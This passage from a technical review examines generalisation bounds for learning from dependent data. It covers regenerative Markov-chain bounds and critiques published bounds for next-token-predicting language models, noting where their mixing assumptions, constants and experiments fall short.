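D is the total length of the completed cycles, H the sum of the squared lengths of those no longer than u, and T the total length of the rest. M is the number of cycles, including the unfinished one, and J is a small number that depends on n/u. The learner can compute all of these. The only unknown is b(u), the expected length of a cycle when cycles no longer than u count as zero.

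With returns to state 0 as regenerations and a cut-off of 85 steps, which is (ln n)² rounded up, the margin on the sticky chain has a computable part of about 0.45 and an unknown part of 0.035. The paper shows that the effective sample size is of order n/m, where m is the mean cycle length, provided the cycles are not too uneven. On the sticky chain, m is only 2, but one in twenty cycles visits state 1, and these cycles last 21 steps on average. The 5,000 or so cycles are therefore worth far fewer than 5,000 independent examples.

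The unknown term is the same for every predictor, so a learner can ignore it when choosing between them. Banerjee and Alquier minimise the computable part of a PAC-Bayes version of this bound. They prove that, if long cycles are exponentially rare, the expected excess risk has the same order, √(ln n/n), as for independent data. If the probability of a cycle longer than t falls only like t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, b(u) can be as large as the leading term, and a margin that omits it is unreliable.

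*A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains* (Jerison, 2026) bounds the error in the estimated distribution of a quantity at all thresholds at once. The leading term again uses the observed cycle lengths. The learner must supply constants B and c such that a cycle exceeds t steps with probability at most B exp(−ct), but these constants affect only a term of order ln(BK)/(cn), where K is the number of cycles. The bound therefore suits chains that converge much faster than can be proved.

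Jerison also explains why some such assumption is necessary. If K observed cycles are all short, long cycles are probably no more common than about one in K, but the data don't show how long one would last. With the third state, very few cycles from state 0 reach that state, but those that do stay for about a million steps, so a cycle spends two steps there on average. Thus b(85) is at least about 2, and M b(u)/D is about 1. The unknown term alone would make the bound vacuous, even though every cycle in the trajectory looks normal.

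The table compares these methods on the sticky chain, for one predictor at 95 per cent confidence and n = 10,000.

| Method | Estimated or observed | What the learner must still assume | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale bound with estimated κ | switching probability | there are only two states | 0.15 |
| Karagulyan and Alquier | pseudo-spectral gap | n is large enough for the estimate | 0.13 if the estimate is accurate |
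| Alquier and Doukhan, K = 3 | influence of each lag | n is beyond an unknown threshold | usually infinite |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | variance of block averages | β at the block length | 0.51 |
| Banerjee and Alquier | cycle lengths | a limit on b(u) | 0.45 plus 0.035 for b(u) |

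## Bounds for models that predict the next token

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from at most the K tokens before it, where K is the length of its context window. If the next token of a text also depends only on the last K tokens, then those K tokens are the state of a Markov chain. Each step of the chain deletes the oldest token and appends a new one. The pairs (X_t, X_{t+1}) used for forecasting on the sticky chain are windows of length 2.

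A vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens gives about 10^4699 possible windows of K = 1,000 tokens. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares the 5 × 10^11 training tokens of GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) with the roughly 10^9632 possible transitions between its windows. A learner that only counted transitions would have no data on almost all of them, so any guarantee has to rely on the model treating similar windows alike.

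A language model that generates text is a Markov chain whose state is the text in its context window, which holds at most K tokens. The learning bounds assume that the training text also has a memory of K tokens. They depend on how fast the training text mixes, which may differ greatly from how fast the model's output mixes. In one example from Zekri and colleagues, a small model trained on 40 binary digits took about 300 steps to approach its stationary distribution, but only 30 when they doubled the temperature, which evens out the next-token probabilities.

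### How long a window takes to forget

Each step copies all but one of the window's K tokens, so two windows that differ only in their newest token remain different until it drops out K steps later. The Dobrushin coefficient is therefore 1 for any number of steps below K, even if the tokens are independent. This delay enters every bound that uses the mixing of windows. In the theorem of Kachaiev and colleagues for kernel least squares, the factor C/(1 − ρ) is 10 for the sticky chain and at least 5,400 for windows of 1,000 independent tokens.

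If the tokens are dependent, the worst-case guarantee can be far weaker. Zekri and colleagues assume that every token has probability at least c_0 in every context. Each step therefore has probability at least Vc_0 of drawing a token uniformly, regardless of the context. K such draws in a row replace the whole window, which happens with probability at least (Vc_0)^K. For Vc_0 = 0.5 and K = 100, this lower bound is 2^(−100), and the resulting bound on the mixing time exceeds 10^32 steps.

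The convergence bound in the paper is weaker still. It uses the smallest probability ε of moving from one full window to another in K steps. The probabilities of moving from a given window to each of the V^K possible windows add up to 1, so ε is at most V^(−K). The paper plots the bound for three language models with ε = 10^(−6), but ε cannot be that large for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of more than one token.

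### Three bounds and their premises

Zekri and colleagues measure error by the total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one. Let R be its expected value and R̂ its average over n training windows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + 2‖Γ‖ √( G ln(2/δ) / n ).

G depends on the vocabulary, the size of the final layer's weights, the temperature and c_0. ‖Γ‖ is the norm of Paulin's mixing matrix for the windows.

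The theorem applies only to a model fixed in advance, so it does not cover the model that training selects. The bound cannot hold for all models at once, because G does not grow with the number of parameters in the inner layers, and a large enough network can memorise the training windows. R̂ also contains the true next-token distribution, so nobody can compute it for real text.

The paper does not estimate ‖Γ‖ and omits it when calculating predicted errors for eight Llama and Gemma models. This is equivalent to setting it to 1, its value for independent windows. But consecutive windows overlap, so each row of Γ starts with K ones, where K is the window length. For a long text, ‖Γ‖ is therefore at least about K, even if the tokens are independent. The predicted errors lie between about 0.007 and 0.022. Multiplying them by K, which is at least 1,000, gives 7 or more, but the error measure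 used here, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, cannot exceed 2.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, do cover the trained model. Their training data S consist of N independent trajectories of n tokens each, and the scores that the model gives to tokens must lie between −B and B. The bound contains the mutual information I(S; W), which measures how much the learned parameters W reveal about the data. The proof combines Paulin's coupling with the relative-entropy inequality behind PAC-Bayes bounds. For the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, it shows that

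expected gap ≤ (2B + ln V) √( τ_w I(S; W) / (2Nn) ).

Here τ_w is the number of steps per effective example when Paulin's bound is applied to the window chain. The corresponding number for single states of the sticky chain is 59. τ_w is at least 4K, because the window chain needs at least K steps to mix.

For a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with K = 1,000, the mutual information is at most 7.8 × 10^10. Using this value with B = 1 and τ_w = 4,000, the bound on the gap is about 160, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. The true mutual information may be much smaller, but it is hard to estimate.

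Another version of the theorem replaces τ_w with a quantity based on the mixing time of single tokens, and 2B with 2B(1 + 2K). This version can fail if the text has a memory longer than one token. Suppose the first two tokens are independent coin tosses and the text repeats them in turn forever. Each token is independent of the one before it, so the paper's definition gives a mixing time of 1. But every token after the second repeats one of the first two, so a longer text does not reduce the gap.

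For a predictor with a single attention layer, the paper replaces the mutual information with an explicit expression. The gap in error rate, with a margin θ required of correct predictions, is then of order

(C⁴K/θ²) √( τ_w ln(KVNn) / (Nn) ),

where C limits the size of the weight matrices. Since τ_w is at least 4K, this bound is at least of order K^1.5.

*Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues, 2024) bounds the generalisation gap for a whole class of transformers trained on a single trajectory. The bound applies when the states are bounded vectors, the chain contracts in Wasserstein distance at every step, and the target is a smooth, noise-free function of the state. It eventually shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the first s derivatives of the transformers in the class, with s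 chosen to suit n. For D-dimensional inputs, using s derivatives gives a rate of n^(−s/D) when 2s < D.

The constants in this bound are explicit, but the eventual rate may apply only after an extremely large number of steps. A window of 1,000 tokens with ten numbers per token has D = 10,000. With only first derivatives, the rate is n^(−1/D), which falls by 0.3 per cent over a trillion steps. The rate 1/√n requires more than 5,000 derivatives, and according to the paper, the size of such derivatives tends to grow factorially.

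Text also violates two of the assumptions. The same window can be followed by different tokens, so the next token is not a noise-free function of the window. If two windows differ only in their newest token, one step moves that difference to the next position without shrinking it, so the window chain does not contract in the ordinary distance.

### Fading influences and typical windows

Text can lose its dependence on the original window without 100 fresh tokens in a row. Suppose that each token is drawn fresh with probability 0.5 and is otherwise copied from a random position among the last 100. A later token depends on the original window only through an unbroken series of copies, each of which has probability 0.5 and reaches back at most 100 steps. After 900 steps, the chance that any token in the current window traces back to the original one in this way is below 0.2. The mixing time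 is therefore at most 900 steps, compared with the worst-case bound of more than 10^32.

The lag influences of Alquier and Doukhan add up to 0.5 in this example. Whenever they add up to less than 1, the window chain contracts in a distance that gives older tokens less weight. For instance, suppose the influence at lag j is 0.5 × 2^(−j), and a difference at lag j has weight 2^(1−j) in the distance between two windows. After one step, the copied difference has half its old weight, and the chance that it makes the new tokens differ adds another quarter of that old weight. The distance therefore shrinks by at least a quarter at every step, which means κ is at least 0.25 for any window length.

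This contraction helps only when the loss barely depends on old tokens, so it does not help with a model that quotes from the start of its window. The influence at each lag is also a worst case over contexts. If a text repeats a password given 500 tokens earlier, changing one token of the original almost certainly changes the repetition. Similar passages exist for every lag, so the influences in real text could sum to far more than 1.

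Average-case mixing coefficients such as β(k) give such passages little weight if they are rare, but they do not remove typical dependence. After 1,000 tokens of a Portuguese cookbook, the next 1,000 are very likely to be in Portuguese and about food, so β(k) stays large for k up to the length of the book.

### Many documents against one trajectory

A training corpus usually contains many documents, and independence between them can replace mixing within them. Suppose that the losses on any two tokens of the same document have correlation r, however far apart the tokens are. For N independent documents of n tokens each, the variance-based effective sample size is

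n_eff = Nn / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.01, ten million documents of 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 900 million independent tokens, while a single document of ten billion tokens is equivalent to only 100 independent tokens. Documents that copy or quote each other are not fully independent, which reduces the advantage of having many documents.

Treating each document as one example removes the need for a mixing condition, as with records from separate subjects. In the setting of Kavian and colleagues, the average loss on a document lies between 0 and 2B + ln V, so the expected gap is at most (2B + ln V)√(I(S; W)/(2N)). This bound is tighter than their window bound whenever documents are shorter than 4K tokens. For the seven-billion-parameter model and documents of 1,000 tokens, it halves the bound from 160 to 80, which is still too large to be useful. *On the Generalization Ability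 of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* uses Rademacher complexity to derive a bound for transformers that depends on both the number of sequences and the number of tokens.

Adding more training documents is not always better than using longer ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study independent strings of random letters and a target that the model class can represent exactly. Two models may agree on all short strings and first differ after at most C informative letters. The bound on the error for longer strings is proportional to 1/(Na), where N is the number of training strings and a is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with success probability one over the size of the alphabet.

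For two letters and C = 15, a rises from 0.00003 at length 15 to 0.57 at length 30. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as using 19,000 times as many strings. In the paper's experiments, where test strings were five times longer than training strings, increasing the length could also be the better use of a fixed number of tokens. Once the strings are long enough to show the relevant behaviour, adding more strings helps more than lengthening them.

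### Experiments on scaling and on measured performance

The most direct test of how error depends on n and on mixing uses prompts rather than training text. Zekri and colleagues gave four language models a trajectory of a random three-state chain and compared their next-state probabilities with the true kernel. The error of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell roughly like n^(−1/2), while two Llama 2 models followed this rate less closely. With Mistral 7B, chains that mixed more slowly produced larger errors in short prompts, as the theory predicts, but the n^(−1/2) trend dominated after about 20 states.

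The theorem behind this test refers to the mixing time of the growing prompt, which is infinite because the prompt always contains its first state. The experiment reports finite values between 4.6 and 43.7, on a scale where the sticky chain's mixing time is 59, so these must be mixing times of the three-state chain.

Counting transitions gives the same n^(−1/2) rate, and on a chain with three states it did about as well as Gemma 2B. On a random walk with 700 states, Gemma 2B did better than counting. The walk moves in much the same way from every position, so a model can pool evidence across states, which counting does not do. The experiment therefore supports the predicted scaling but gives little information about the constants for transformers.

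Kavian and colleagues trained models with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Longer contexts reduced both training and test loss but widened the gap between them. On hourly temperature readings from electrical equipment, the test loss was 0.82 with a context of 2, fell to 0.73 with a context of about 32, and then rose slightly. The gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17.

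This agrees with the direction the theory predicts, though the authors do not present it as a numerical check. How much the window bound grows with the context depends on the unknown mixing time of the data. The version based on single tokens does not have this problem. For the temperature readings, which the authors round to 20 levels, that version grows almost fortyfold between contexts of 2 and 128, even with B = 1 and the same mutual information throughout. The measured gap grew less than threefold. An upper bound may grow faster than the gap, but it then poorly predicts how much a longer context widens the gap.

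Only Zekri and colleagues compare their formula with the performance of large models. Their predicted errors correlate with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, within the four Llama models and within the four Gemma models, but the two families follow different trends. The formula divides by the square root of the number of training tokens, and models trained on more text tend to score higher, so many other formulas would produce a similar correlation. Because the calculation omits ‖Γ‖, it cannot be used to test whether dependence in the training text affects the scores.
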